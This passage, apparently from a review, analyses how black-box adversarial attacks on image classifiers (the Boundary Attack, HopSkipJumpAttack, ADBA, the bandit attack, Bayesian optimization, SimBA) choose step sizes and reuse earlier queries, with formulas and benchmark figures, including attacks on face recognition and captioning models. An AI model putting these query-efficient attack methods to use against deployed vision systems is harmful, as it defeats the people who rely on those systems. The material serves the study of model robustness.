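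### What a wrong step costs over a whole run

If the step is always the best length, each query reduces the distance by an average fraction of 0.202/d. In 1,000 dimensions, reducing the distance a hundredfold takes ln(100) × 1,000/0.202, or about 23,000 queries. For a fixed step, s grows as the distance shrinks, and adding up the expected progress along the way gives the totals below.

| Step | Queries for a tenfold reduction | Queries for a hundredfold reduction |
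|---|---|---|
| Always the best length | about 11,000 | about 23,000 |
| Fixed, right for the final distance | about 23,000 | about 210,000 |
| Fixed, best single length in hindsight | about 15,000 | about 76,000 |
| Fixed, right for the starting distance | tens of billions | effectively never |

The fixed step suited to the final distance is a hundred times too short at the start of the hundredfold reduction, and it uses most of its queries covering the early part of that distance. The fixed step suited to the start works well at first and then stalls. After 23,000 queries it has brought the image only about four times closer, and once the image is ten times closer, each query would have about a 1 in 2 billion chance of success.

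These totals support the case for adapting the step, but the saving depends on how far the distance has to fall. Over a hundredfold reduction, adapting saves about 70% of the queries even against the best fixed length. Over a tenfold reduction, it saves only about a quarter. Real runs are often closer to tenfold. In the ImageNet tests of HopSkipJumpAttack by Chen and colleagues, the median ℓ2 distortion fell about twelvefold between 1,000 and 20,000 queries for untargeted attacks, and less than sevenfold for targeted ones. In runs like these, an attacker with a good fixed step would need more queries than one who adapts it, but not ten times as many. However, the best fixed length depends on where the run will end, which the attacker doesn't know at the start, and choosing a step that is too long is disastrous.

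The model also applies less well to attacks that don't need to find the nearest point on the boundary. NES, for example, only has to cross the boundary somewhere within a fixed distortion limit, so its step doesn't have to keep shrinking. The case for adapting the step is strongest for decision-based attacks that keep reducing the distortion.

Even with a perfect step size, the number of queries is proportional to d. A 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 values, so the same formula gives about 3.4 million queries for a hundredfold reduction. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries to converge on ResNet-50, which is the same order of magnitude, but the model behind the formula is too crude for the agreement to mean much.

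### The Boundary Attack's two steps

The Boundary Attack already adapts its step size, which complicates the common explanation that early attacks were slow because their steps were fixed. Its two step lengths, δ for a sideways move and ε for a move towards the original photograph, are fractions of the current distance to that photograph. The actual moves therefore shrink as the distance shrinks, even when δ and ε stay the same.

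In each iteration, the attack draws random Gaussian noise and scales it to δ times the current image's distance from the original photograph. It projects the perturbed image onto a sphere around the original, so this sideways move leaves the distance unchanged, and then queries the model. If the model still misclassifies the image, the attack moves it towards the original by ε times the distance and queries again.

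Brendel and colleagues adjust each length according to its own success rate. If the boundary is roughly flat over the length of the sideways move, about half of these moves should stay on the misclassified side. They therefore reduce δ when the rate is well below 50% and increase it when the rate is close to 50% or higher. They shorten ε when too few inward moves succeed and lengthen it when too many do. They compare the method to trust-region optimization, in which an algorithm uses a simple local approximation only as far as it remains accurate. The closer the attack gets to the original, the smaller ε usually has to be, and the attack has converged when ε reaches zero.

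The Boundary Attack's 50% target for sideways moves is higher than the one-fifth rule's target, but the two serve different purposes. The sideways move is meant to find a point from which the inward move can succeed, rather than to reduce the distance. A success rate near 50% shows only that the boundary still looks flat at that scale, whereas in the hidden-point model it means that the step is far too short. The one-fifth rule is closer in purpose to the adjustment of ε. AHA, a 2021 attack that uses its whole query history, also uses a ratio to set its step.

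Tracking a success rate requires a small memory of earlier answers, and the estimate takes time to become reliable. If the true rate is 50%, the rate measured over 30 moves will often fall anywhere between 32% and 68%. The Boundary Attack must estimate two such rates, and it can test the inward move only when the sideways move has succeeded.

The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this slow start might matter. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the median distortion of the untargeted Boundary Attack was 36.86 after 1,000 queries, 31.95 after 5,000 and 2.71 after 20,000. The logarithm of the median distortion fell between four and five times faster per query from 5,000 to 20,000 queries than from 1,000 to 5,000. A step that starts at the wrong length and adjusts slowly would produce this pattern, but so might the shape of the boundary far from the original photograph.

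### Shrinking after failures, resetting after success

In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) built the Biased Boundary Attack, a version of the Boundary Attack that favours certain directions, and wanted good results within 15,000 queries. At that budget, they found that the success statistics were very noisy and that the original step-size adjustment made the attack worse. They thought the adjustment suited a long run towards near-zero distortion better than a short one.

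Brunner and colleagues first changed the starting values for both fractions from 0.01, the value suggested in the original code. They used 0.05 for the sideways move and 0.002 for the inward one, so each iteration explored further to the side but made a smaller move inward. More proposals succeeded, and the attack got stuck less often.

They also replaced the success rates with a count of consecutive failures. As the count rises, both step sizes shrink towards zero. They return to their original values immediately after a success, or after 50 failures in a row. This rule reacts within a few queries, whereas a success rate needs dozens. The attack often reached the 50-failure reset when it drew ordinary noise, but very rarely when it drew smooth noise patterns, so the best step rule may depend on how the attack chooses its directions.

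The rule's weakness is that it keeps no record of which step lengths have worked. Suppose the best step late in a run is a fifth of the original one, and the steps shrink evenly over the 50 tries. After every success, the attack goes back to a step five times too long. Under the hidden-point model, each of the next 20 queries has about a 3% chance of success or less. Brunner and colleagues report the same problem in practice, finding that after about 10,000 queries the rule wastes samples by returning to large steps too often. They suggest bringing back part of the original adjustment or gradually lowering the value the steps return to.

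Their evidence on step rules is mostly informal. In a targeted test on Inception v3, the attack with the new settings but no preferred directions reached its distortion target on 33% of 1,000 images within 15,000 queries. They say this seems better than others' reported results for the Boundary Attack, and suggest that their starting images or settings may be the reason. They give no figures comparing the old and new rules under otherwise equal conditions, so the size of the gain is unknown.

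### Step search in HopSkipJumpAttack

HopSkipJumpAttack can find a good step size with far fewer queries than random search because it chooses the direction first. It uses its probes to make one gradient estimate, then tries several lengths along that direction. Random search pairs every new length with a new random direction, so either might be the reason a step fails.

In iteration t, the attack first tries a step length equal to the remaining distance divided by √t. If the model still classifies the resulting image correctly, the attack halves the step until the model misclassifies the image. It then returns to the boundary by binary search.

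Each halving takes one query, so ten queries can shorten the step about a thousandfold. At iteration 25, the attack uses 500 probes for the gradient estimate and about 26 queries for the binary search, so a few halvings add almost nothing to the total. An overlong step therefore wastes few queries here, whereas in random search it can stop progress completely.

The starting length comes from a theorem. Chen and colleagues consider a smooth two-class problem and an attacker who has the true gradient at each boundary point. They look at the angle between that gradient and the line from the original photograph to the current image. At a locally closest boundary point the two line up and the cosine of the angle is 1. If the step is the current distance times t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, they prove that

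1 − cosine ≤ c · t^(q−1)

for some constant c. The bound shrinks faster when q is smaller, which is a reason to choose q close to 1/2. The attack uses exactly 1/2, a value just outside the range that the theorem covers. It also works with an estimated gradient and halves its steps, and the theorem includes neither. The theorem is therefore a good motivation for the rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack converges.

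The attack also adapts its sampling radius. The radius has to be large enough for the probes to fall on both sides of the boundary. Binary search leaves the image slightly off the boundary, by up to d^(−3/2) times the distance D from which the search started. A random probe at radius δ moves only about δ/√d in the direction that crosses the boundary, because the rest of its length goes sideways. To cover the gap, δ/√d must be about as large as D·d^(−3/2), which gives

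δ ≈ D/d.

A radius much larger than that makes the estimate less accurate because the boundary curves. Chen and colleagues show that the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient is at least 1 minus a term proportional to (δd)². With δ = D/d, this term is proportional to D², so the bound on this error shrinks as the attack reduces D. With a fixed radius, this part of the error would not shrink.

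This scaling assumes that the model can distinguish extremely similar images. In the untargeted ImageNet test, the median distortion after 1,000 queries is 9.75, which gives a radius of about 0.000065 for the whole image. Spread over the image's 150,528 numbers, that is a typical change of less than 0.0000002 per number, over 20,000 times smaller than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. An attacker would have to use a much larger radius against a service that accepts only ordinary image files, and would get a worse estimate.

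The number of probes also grows with each iteration, so the attack takes long steps with rough estimates at the start and shorter steps with more careful estimates later.

In the same ImageNet test, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median distortion of 2.30 after 5,000 queries, lower than the 2.71 that the Boundary Attack reached after 20,000. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to using the answers that the Boundary Attack discards, so the step search can't account for all of it.

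### Comparing directions without measuring them

Finding the right length takes queries in some attacks, and an attack that measures every length precisely can use more queries than the precision saves. For example, RayS, the ℓ∞ attack that depends on comparing directions, runs a binary search to find how far it must go in a given direction before the label changes. In the experiments of *ADBA*, this search took about 10 queries on average to reach an accuracy of 0.001.

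To choose between two directions, an attacker only needs to know which one reaches the boundary sooner, not the exact distance along each. ADBA tests both directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, and the attacker has learned this from two queries.

Like RayS, the attack changes every pixel value by the same amount r, either up or down, so a direction is just a list of plus and minus signs. It starts with all signs positive and r = 1, the largest change possible. It then proceeds as follows:

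1. Divide the list of signs into two equal blocks. Flip the first block to get one candidate direction, and flip the second block instead to get another.
2. Query both candidates at the current r. If neither changes the label, keep the current direction and go on to the next pair of blocks.
3. If exactly one changes the label, adopt it and keep r as it is.
4. If both change the label, try a smaller r. Raise it again if both fail and lower it further if both succeed, until exactly one candidate works. Adopt that candidate together with the r that separated them.
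5. After using every block of the current size, divide the list into blocks half as large and continue until r is within the distortion limit or the budget runs out.

The attack also saves queries by never measuring the smallest r at which its current direction works. That direction works at the current r but might also work at a much smaller one, so a new candidate that works at the current r can replace a better direction. Preliminary experiments in *ADBA* suggested that checking for this would double the queries for very little improvement.

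When both candidates succeed, the attack must choose the next distance r to test. Suppose the two boundary distances are independent and follow the same distribution. If a is the probability that a candidate works at the tested distance, the probability that exactly one of the two works is 2a(1 − a). This is largest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The best distance to test is therefore the median of the distribution, and separating two candidates takes two attempts on average, or four queries.

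The improved version, ADBA-md, uses this median instead of the midpoint of the remaining range. Boundary distances tend to cluster near the current r. Under the curve that *ADBA* fits to these distances, the first lower test falls at about 73% of the current r, compared with 50% for the midpoint. Each comparison then takes fewer queries, but each success shrinks r by less. Across six ImageNet classifiers, the median version used 18% to 24% fewer queries per iteration but needed 1% to 18% more iterations, so it used 6% to 20% fewer queries overall.

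The independence assumption is doubtful. The two candidates differ in only two blocks, and late in a run those blocks are small. Nearly identical directions should have nearly identical boundary distances, which makes the candidates harder to separate. *ADBA* cites the measured average of 3.4 to 3.9 queries per iteration as evidence that four queries is about right. But that average includes iterations that end after two queries because neither candidate works, so it doesn't show how many queries it takes to separate two candidates that both work.

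The overall savings are still large. The table shows each attack's mean number of queries, with medians in brackets. The tests used 1,000 images per classifier, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Both attacks succeeded on at least 98.8% of images.

| Classifier | RayS | ADBA-md | Reduction in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 470 (295) | 198 (115) | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,244 (721) | 686 (273) | 45% |
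| Inception v3 | 672 (339) | 377 (148) | 44% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1,005 (414) | 629 (188) | 37% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 670 (321) | 311 (132) | 54% |

The table leaves out the sixth classifier, DenseNet-161, because its mean and median for RayS are identical to those given for HopSkipJumpAttack on Inception v3, which looks like a copying error. With a budget of 1,000 queries, ADBA succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%, so ADBA's advantage doesn't depend on a large budget.

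The comparison with HopSkipJumpAttack is less convincing. *ADBA* reports that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 12.7% of images for ResNet-50. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, its median ℓ∞ distortion on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of the images were well within a limit of 0.05. Differences in the training of the two ResNet-50 models and in the attack's settings might explain the gap. RayS, which succeeds almost every time in the same tests, is the better baseline.

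*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a later attack by the same team, avoids precise measurement in a different way. It combines the current direction with the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and uses a weight k to set how far to turn towards the normal. Turning a little brings the boundary closer, but turning too far makes it more distant again. *TtBA* avoids the obvious way to find the best k, which is to try many values and run a binary search for the boundary distance at each.

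TtBA instead looks for one particular value, k_bridge, at which the boundary is exactly as far away as it was in the original direction. Since that distance is already known, one query is enough to check whether a given k is too large, and a single binary search finds k_bridge. The attack then uses two thirds of k_bridge, which Wang and colleagues observed gives a nearly optimal direction. Half of k_bridge would be best if the distance fell and rose symmetrically between zero and k_bridge. They report better results than earlier attacks on most of the datasets and models they tried, from small images of handwritten digits to ImageNet. They also found that the search can settle on a direction that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. No choice of k would fix this, so they added a separate procedure to detect and escape such cases.

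## The case for remembering earlier queries

A good step length gets the most progress from a direction, but gradient-based attacks spend most of their queries finding that direction. NES draws new noise patterns for each estimate and discards the results of earlier queries. How much information this wastes depends on whether NES already extracts all it can from its latest queries, and on how much the earlier ones still reveal about the current gradient. Ilyas and colleagues examined both questions in *Prior Convictions*.

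### The least-squares limit

Suppose the attacker measures the slope of the loss along q random directions in a space of d dimensions. If the directions are the rows of a matrix A, g is the unknown gradient and y is the list of slopes, then

y = Ag.

This is q equations in d unknowns. With 100 directions and 268,203 pixel values, infinitely many gradients fit the answers equally well. Least squares chooses the shortest of them, while NES multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results:

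least-squares estimate = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

NES estimate = Aᵀy

The factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹ in the least-squares estimate corrects for overlap between directions. NES lacks this factor, so it counts the shared part of two similar directions twice. Random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular, so there is little overlap to correct and the two estimates are nearly equal.

The theorem compares how well each estimate lines up with the gradient, measured by its inner product with g. With probability at least 1 − p, least squares is ahead by at most something of the order of

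√((q/d) · log³(q/p)) · ‖g‖².

This gap shrinks to zero as d grows, but the explicit bound on it is too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. For 100 directions in 300,000 dimensions, Ilyas and colleagues bound the gap at 1.25‖g‖², while the least-squares inner product averages only (q/d)‖g‖², or about 0.0003‖g‖². A more direct calculation still supports the conclusion. At that size, AAᵀ typically differs from the identity matrix by less than 4%, so NES falls short of least squares by at most about 4%.

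Two further results make least squares the best choice. When measurement errors are random, it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. When there are fewer directions than dimensions, the shortest solution has the smallest variance among the estimates that fit every measurement. Both results take the directions as given and treat the gradient as an unknown vector. If a single gradient is equally likely to point anywhere, choosing each direction based on earlier slopes wouldn't help either, because the unmeasured part of the gradient could still point anywhere in the remaining space.

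A sparse gradient, one with only a few large entries, would be an exception, because a technique called compressive sensing can recover sparse vectors from few measurements. Ilyas and colleagues examined the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet photographs using raw pixel values, wavelets and a basis from principal component analysis, and found no useful sparsity in any of these representations.

### What the previous gradient is worth

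Earlier gradient estimates give the attacker information about the next gradient. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the true gradients at successive steps had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. The gradients stayed clearly correlated even when a single step had an ℓ2 length of 4.0, a typical limit for the total distortion.

An attacker on Inception v3 would have to measure about 217,000 slopes to reach a cosine of 0.9 (a squared cosine of 0.81) from random directions alone. But the attacker has only a poor estimate of the previous gradient, so the real benefit is much smaller.

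A rough calculation shows how much smaller. Let C be the squared cosine between the old estimate and the old gradient. If the gradient then turns in a random direction until its cosine with the old one is 0.9, the old estimate keeps a squared cosine of about 0.81C with the new gradient. Measuring q fresh directions adds about q/d. Repeating this many times, with the best possible weighting, the squared cosine settles at

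C = (q/d) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 · q/d.

Perfect use of memory would therefore make the squared cosine about five times larger, and the cosine 2.3 times larger. With 50 directions on Inception v3, the angle to the true gradient would fall from 89.2 to 88.2 degrees. That is still almost perpendicular, but guaranteed progress per step is proportional to the squared cosine, so it would also rise about fivefold.

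The factor depends strongly on how far the image moves between estimates. If shorter steps raised the correlation to 0.99, memory could help by a factor of 50. At a correlation of 0.5, it would add only a third. An attack that takes very long steps therefore gains little from memory. The calculation assumes that each turn of the gradient is independent of the last. If all the gradients along a run share a common component, older estimates stay useful for longer.

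### How the bandit attack remembers

The attack that Ilyas and colleagues built on this correlation takes its name from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the payoff of that action. Here the action is a guess at the gradient, and the payoff is the slope of the loss in the guessed direction. The attack stores its guess in a latent vector v, which starts at zero and carries over from one round to the next. Each round has four steps:

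1. Move the image a fixed distance h in the direction of v, staying within the distortion limit.
2. Draw a fresh noise pattern u.
3. Query two probes, x + ε(v + δu) and x + ε(v − δu), where ε sets how far the probes lie from the image and δ sets how much noise they contain.
4. Add u to v, weighted by the difference between the two losses.

With f for the loss and η for a learning rate, the update in the ℓ2 version is

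v ← v + η · [f(x + ε(v + δu)) − f(x + ε(v − δu))] / (εδ) · u.

v turns towards u if the loss is higher at the first probe, and away from u if it is higher at the second. The noise is a poor guess on its own, but over many rounds its useful parts add up while the useless parts largely cancel.

Both probes contain v, but for small probes its contribution cancels in the subtraction, so the difference between the two losses is about 2εδ times the slope along u, as in NES. The bandit attack also draws its noise patterns from the same distribution in every round, so it still samples new directions without regard to earlier answers. Its memory affects where the probes sit and which way the image moves.

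In this version of the attack, v is the sum of all earlier updates, weighted equally. The ℓ∞ version uses a multiplicative update that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. Each entry equals tanh(ηS), where S is the sum of all past updates for that pixel. An entry close to 1 or −1 therefore changes sign only after large or numerous updates in the opposite direction. Neither version stores the individual answers or the points where the attack obtained them, so old measurements can't be distinguished from recent ones.

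Ilyas and colleagues compared the latent vector with the true gradient during the attacks and found it better aligned than the NES estimates, which is direct evidence that the memory works as intended. The 30% saving in queries from the time prior, however, is the joint effect of memory and a different step schedule. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the bandit attack moved the image after every two queries, while NES made a move of the same size only after every 100. Moving so often makes sense only with a stored estimate, because a single pair of queries gives almost no information about the gradient.

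The bandit attack is still in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds on it and five other score-based attacks, and only the bandit attack carries a gradient estimate between iterations. NES and ZO-signSGD, a similar method, estimate the gradient from scratch each time. SimBA, SignHunter and Square Attack keep a change if it raises the loss and record nothing about the changes that do not.

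### Momentum

The simplest memory is a running average of past gradient estimates. After each estimate ĝ, the attacker updates a stored vector m,

m ← βm + (1 − β)ĝ,

and moves the image along m instead of ĝ. With β = 0.9, an estimate loses a tenth of its weight with every step, so after ten steps it has about a third of its original weight. The average affects the next queries only by changing where the image goes. It discards the individual answers, and it gives a lucky estimate and an unlucky one of the same age the same weight.

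Momentum resembles the bandit attack with forgetting added, but the evidence that it saves a similar number of queries is mixed. *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) compares three methods on one handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. ZO-RMSProp, which in its standard form has no momentum, adjusts the step for each pixel based on how large its estimated slopes have recently been. ZO-AdaMM does the same and adds momentum. They needed about 15,600 and 15,500 iterations on average, so momentum made no detectable difference. R-AdaZO, the new method, also uses the averaged direction to set the step for each pixel, and it needed only 2,900. This suggests that the memory was more useful for choosing step sizes than for choosing the direction.

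Other recent methods store the queries themselves and reuse them in later estimates. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that its method, ZoAR, succeeded 5.92 times faster than estimating from fresh directions alone when both used ZO-AdaMM's update rule. The advantage was smaller under R-AdaZO's rule, probably because R-AdaZO already averages out much of the noise that reusing queries would remove.

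*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reuse. Its method, ZoVH, estimates both the slope and the curvature of the loss. It was three times as fast as the plain baseline without reuse and four times as fast with it. If both figures refer to the same baseline, reusing old queries cut the number of iterations by a further quarter, and the rest of the gain came from other parts of the method.

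All three tests used digit images with 784 pixels and counted iterations rather than queries. An Inception v3 input has about 340 times as many values. The tests show that work on memory in score-based attacks has continued, but they are weak evidence about large classifiers.

### Learning the shape of successful steps

Decision-based attacks can't average gradients as easily, because most queries return only a yes or a no. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, changed the distribution of the random steps instead. Their Evolutionary Attack proposes random steps like the Boundary Attack, but it uses a separate noise variance for each coordinate and raises the variance for coordinates that past successful steps changed consistently.

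The method simplifies CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy that learns a covariance matrix describing how large the random steps should be in each direction and how coordinates should move together. Dong and colleagues searched 6,075 coordinates, for which a full matrix would have almost 37 million entries. They kept only the 6,075 diagonal entries, so the attack learns which coordinates matter but not which combinations of them matter.

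After a successful step z, drawn at overall scale σ, the attack updates two records:

p ← 0.99p + 0.141 · z/σ

cᵢ ← 0.999cᵢ + 0.001pᵢ²

The evolution path p is a sum of successful steps in which older steps count for less, and cᵢ is the variance for coordinate i. The number 0.141 keeps p at a stable size when successive steps are unrelated. If successful steps keep changing a coordinate in the same direction, its entry in p grows to about 14 times a single step, and its variance moves towards about 200 times the normal value. If the changes alternate in direction, they cancel in p and the variance stays low.

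Squaring pᵢ then removes the sign, so the attack records that a coordinate is worth changing but not in which direction. The next random step is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The attack also updates neither record after a failed query, so it discards that query's direction. Failures affect only the success rate, which the one-fifth rule uses to control the pull towards the original photograph.

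The attack also uses the stored variances to choose which coordinates to change. In each iteration it changes only a twentieth of them, favouring those with high variance. An ablation by Dong and colleagues measures these effects separately. In their test, the attack tries to make a face recognition system fail to match two photographs of the same person. The table gives the mean squared distortion after 10,000 queries, in units of 10⁻⁴. The last row shows the complete attack and comes from their main results.

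| Version | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned variances | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Learned variances | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Also changing only a random subset of coordinates | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Subset chosen by the learned variances | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Also searching a coarser 45 × 45 grid | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Learning the variances reduced the distortion by 8% to 10%, and using them to choose the coordinates reduced it by a further 13% to 16%, so memory reduced it by roughly a fifth in total. Changing a random subset of the coordinates, which needs no memory, reduced it about as much. The coarser grid, which doesn't use memory either, reduced it fivefold. After 10,000 queries on SphereFace, the complete attack had about a twentieth of the Boundary Attack's distortion, but most of that improvement can't come from memory.

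An attack can also move a distribution towards adversarial images while storing little from earlier queries. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack*, first train a neural process, a network that learns how the pixels of ordinary images relate to one another. They then use NES to search over its internal variables. The centre of the search moves after each batch of queries, and the next batch adds fresh noise of fixed size. The attack stores only its current position, and its extra information comes from ordinary images rather than from earlier queries.

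### Keeping every answer

Bayesian optimization goes furthest in the other direction by storing every query together with its answer. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the loss at any point and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. The model assumes that nearby inputs have similar losses, and a function called the kernel specifies how quickly the similarity falls with distance. For a possible query x,

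prediction = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

variance = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x),

where y lists the past answers, k(x) lists the similarity of x to each past query, and K contains the similarities of the past queries to each other. Near many past queries the variance is small, and far from all of them it is large.

An acquisition function combines the predicted loss and its standard deviation into a score for each possible query. A common choice adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction, which favours points where the loss is probably high or very uncertain. On their own computer, the attacker searches for the point with the highest score, which uses no queries, and then queries the target model at that point. A failed query is as useful as a successful one because it lowers the predictions for nearby points. The scores also keep their signs and sizes.

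*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) applied Bayesian optimization to score-based attacks and reported up to 80% fewer queries than earlier methods at low query budgets. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to attacks that see only labels. It assigned −1 to every change that fails to fool the classifier and 0 to every change that succeeds. To keep the problem small enough, it searched at most 972 dimensions, using smooth wave patterns for ℓ2 attacks and coarse square tiles for ℓ∞ attacks.

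With a budget of 1,000 queries, the attack far outperformed the label-only attacks it was compared with. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 67.5% of images, using an average of 46 queries per success. Sign-OPT, the strongest alternative in that test, succeeded on 10.3%. The result is now dated, since ADBA later succeeded on about 90% of images within the same budget and limit, on a mix of six classifiers.

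This result is doubtful evidence for memory. Every answer before the first success is −1, and the attack stops at the first success. The Gaussian process therefore gets no information about the target except that the points tried so far failed. This lowers the uncertainty around those points, so the next query goes elsewhere. With the same starting points and settings, the attack would propose the same changes in the same order against any classifier, because only the locations of earlier queries guide the search.

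Ablations by Shukla and colleagues support this reading. With an ℓ2 limit of 20 on ResNet-50, their Bayesian optimization attack succeeded on 66.7% of images and Sign-OPT on 43.5%. When they restricted Sign-OPT to the same kind of smooth patterns, it reached 56.0%, closing about half the gap. On VGG16, the same change closed about 90% of it. When they kept Bayesian optimization but replaced the smooth patterns with random ones, success on ResNet-50 fell to 33.3%, below ordinary Sign-OPT. Bayesian optimization spreads its queries well, but this helped only among changes that were already likely to work.

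### Memory combined with a surrogate model

Score-based Bayesian optimization is a better test, because its answers differ from one query to the next. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, ran it with a budget of 1,000 queries on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They also added a surrogate model, a second classifier that the attacker holds. The ordinary Gaussian process starts by predicting the same loss everywhere. Theirs starts from the surrogate's loss f′, multiplied by a weight λ, and uses the stored answers to correct it:

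prediction = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − λy′) + λf′(x),

where y′ lists the surrogate's losses at the past queries. The table shows success rates, with the mean number of queries over successful attacks in brackets. None of these versions restricts the search to a smaller space.

| Attack | Inception v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 53.6% (348) | 61.5% (320) | 41.4% (339) |
| Bandit attack, time prior only | 45.8% (300) | 67.4% (262) | 42.3% (303) |
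| Square Attack | 76.8% (194) | 97.8% (95) | 71.0% (188) |
| Bayesian optimization | 89.2% (169) | 97.8% (133) | 77.5% (219) |
| With surrogate, λ fixed at 1 | 60.8% (186) | 78.7% (136) | 43.9% (223) |
| With surrogate, λ fitted to the answers | 91.4% (115) | 98.7% (95) | 83.6% (189) |

Bayesian optimization without a surrogate succeeded on far more images than NES on all three classifiers, which is the strongest evidence for memory among these attacks. The two methods also search in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Square Attack, which stores only its current image, did as well as Bayesian optimization on MobileNet-v2 with fewer queries.

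The latent vector helped much less at this budget. The bandit attack clearly beat NES on one classifier, roughly matched it on another and did worse on Inception v3, where it had halved the failures at 10,000 queries. The vector starts at zero and each update uses one pair of probes, so it may need more queries to become useful. Different settings could also explain the reversal.

At full weight, the surrogate made the attack much worse than using no surrogate. A theorem by Cheng, Miao and colleagues explains how this can happen. Their bound on the search's total shortfall is proportional to ‖f − f′‖, the distance between the target's loss function and the surrogate's, whereas the bound for ordinary Bayesian optimization is proportional to ‖f‖. In many dimensions, a surrogate that resembles the target only slightly can easily be further from it than a constant guess is. They therefore choose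 the surrogate's weight, λ, that best fits the answers so far. After five iterations, λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate resembled the targets closely, and about 0.4 on ImageNet. The attacker can thus also use stored answers to measure how far to trust other information.

The most striking results, however, are due mostly to a fitted surrogate and have little to do with memory. Cheng, Miao and colleagues also attacked three vision-language models from 2023 that caption images, and counted an attack as successful if the caption no longer named the main object. The success rates were 91% to 97% with a fitted surrogate, compared with 46% to 79% for Bayesian optimization alone. The median number of queries was between 11 and 16, and the first ten were random starting points. A typical attack therefore succeeded within about six guided queries, before there was much history to learn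 from.

### Stale, oversized and self-reinforcing memory

A stored direction becomes less accurate as the image moves, because the loss surface or decision boundary is curved. If the cosine between gradients falls by 10% with every step, the squared cosine of a ten-step-old estimate falls to about an eighth of its original value.

The usual remedy is to discount old estimates at a suitable rate. In a simple model where each gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the previous one, the best policy is to multiply the old estimate by about 0.9 before adding the new measurements. A real attacker doesn't know the correlation, which may also change during the run, so any fixed rate is a compromise. The bandit attack doesn't explicitly discount old updates, so they lose influence only as newer ones accumulate.

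Some information stays useful for longer than a gradient does. In the Evolutionary Attack, a past step loses half its weight in p after about 69 successes, while the information in a coordinate's variance takes about 690 successes to lose half its weight. If one query in five succeeds, those are about 350 and 3,500 queries. The slower rate suits information about which parts of a face matter, since this probably changes little during a run. This is consistent with ZOO, where remembering which regions had changed helped, although remembering old slopes did not.

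Bayesian optimization largely avoids the problem because it stores each queried input with its loss. If the target model is deterministic and doesn't change, that loss is still correct thousands of queries later, though it becomes less relevant as the search moves away from that input.

The standard calculation for using this memory takes time proportional to the cube of the number of stored answers, so ten times as many queries take about a thousand times as much computation. That is manageable for 1,000 queries but not for 100,000. High-dimensional inputs cause a separate difficulty, because random points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart and each answer then reveals little about any other point. Shukla and colleagues considered a direct search over 268,203 dimensions practically infeasible. The results of Cheng, Miao and colleagues suggest that this was too pessimistic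 for attacks that see scores, since their search over the full space fooled Inception v3 on 89.2% of images. Searching a smaller space raised success to 94.1% and reduced the mean number of queries from 169 to 104.

Memory can also trap a search by sending it back to whatever worked first. The Evolutionary Attack has this feedback loop because it changes high-variance coordinates more often, so those coordinates are the most likely to take part in the next success and gain still more variance. The loop is slow, since after 1,000 successful steps, a coordinate that took part in none of them still has more than a third of its variance and can still be randomly selected.

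Fresh randomness is the general protection against such traps. The bandit attack draws a new noise pattern in every round, even after its latent vector has settled on a direction, and the acquisition function adds a bonus to the score of unexplored points. History-PRGF measures the slope along the stored direction as well as along fresh ones. The extra measurement takes only one query, and a stale direction adds almost nothing to the new estimate because its slope is close to zero.

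## The case that the choice of directions matters more

The simplest score-based attacks change the image, query the model, and keep the change if the correct label's score drops relative to the others. They never estimate a gradient. By 2020, papers on two such attacks had reported far fewer queries than the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which carries a gradient estimate from round to round. Neither of the two simpler attacks learns from rejected changes. If these results hold up, the savings must come largely from something other than memory, probably the kind of change these attacks try.

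### SimBA: one direction, two tries

SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, works through a list of directions that all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. In the basic version, each direction is a single pixel value. SimBA-DCT instead uses smooth wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which breaks an image into waves of different frequencies. It begins with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. Each round then goes as follows:

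1. Pick an unused direction at random, add 0.2 times that direction to the image, and query.
2. If the probability of the right label falls, keep the change and start the next round.
3. If it does not, subtract the same amount instead, query again, and keep that change if it works.
4. If neither works, leave the image alone and drop the direction.

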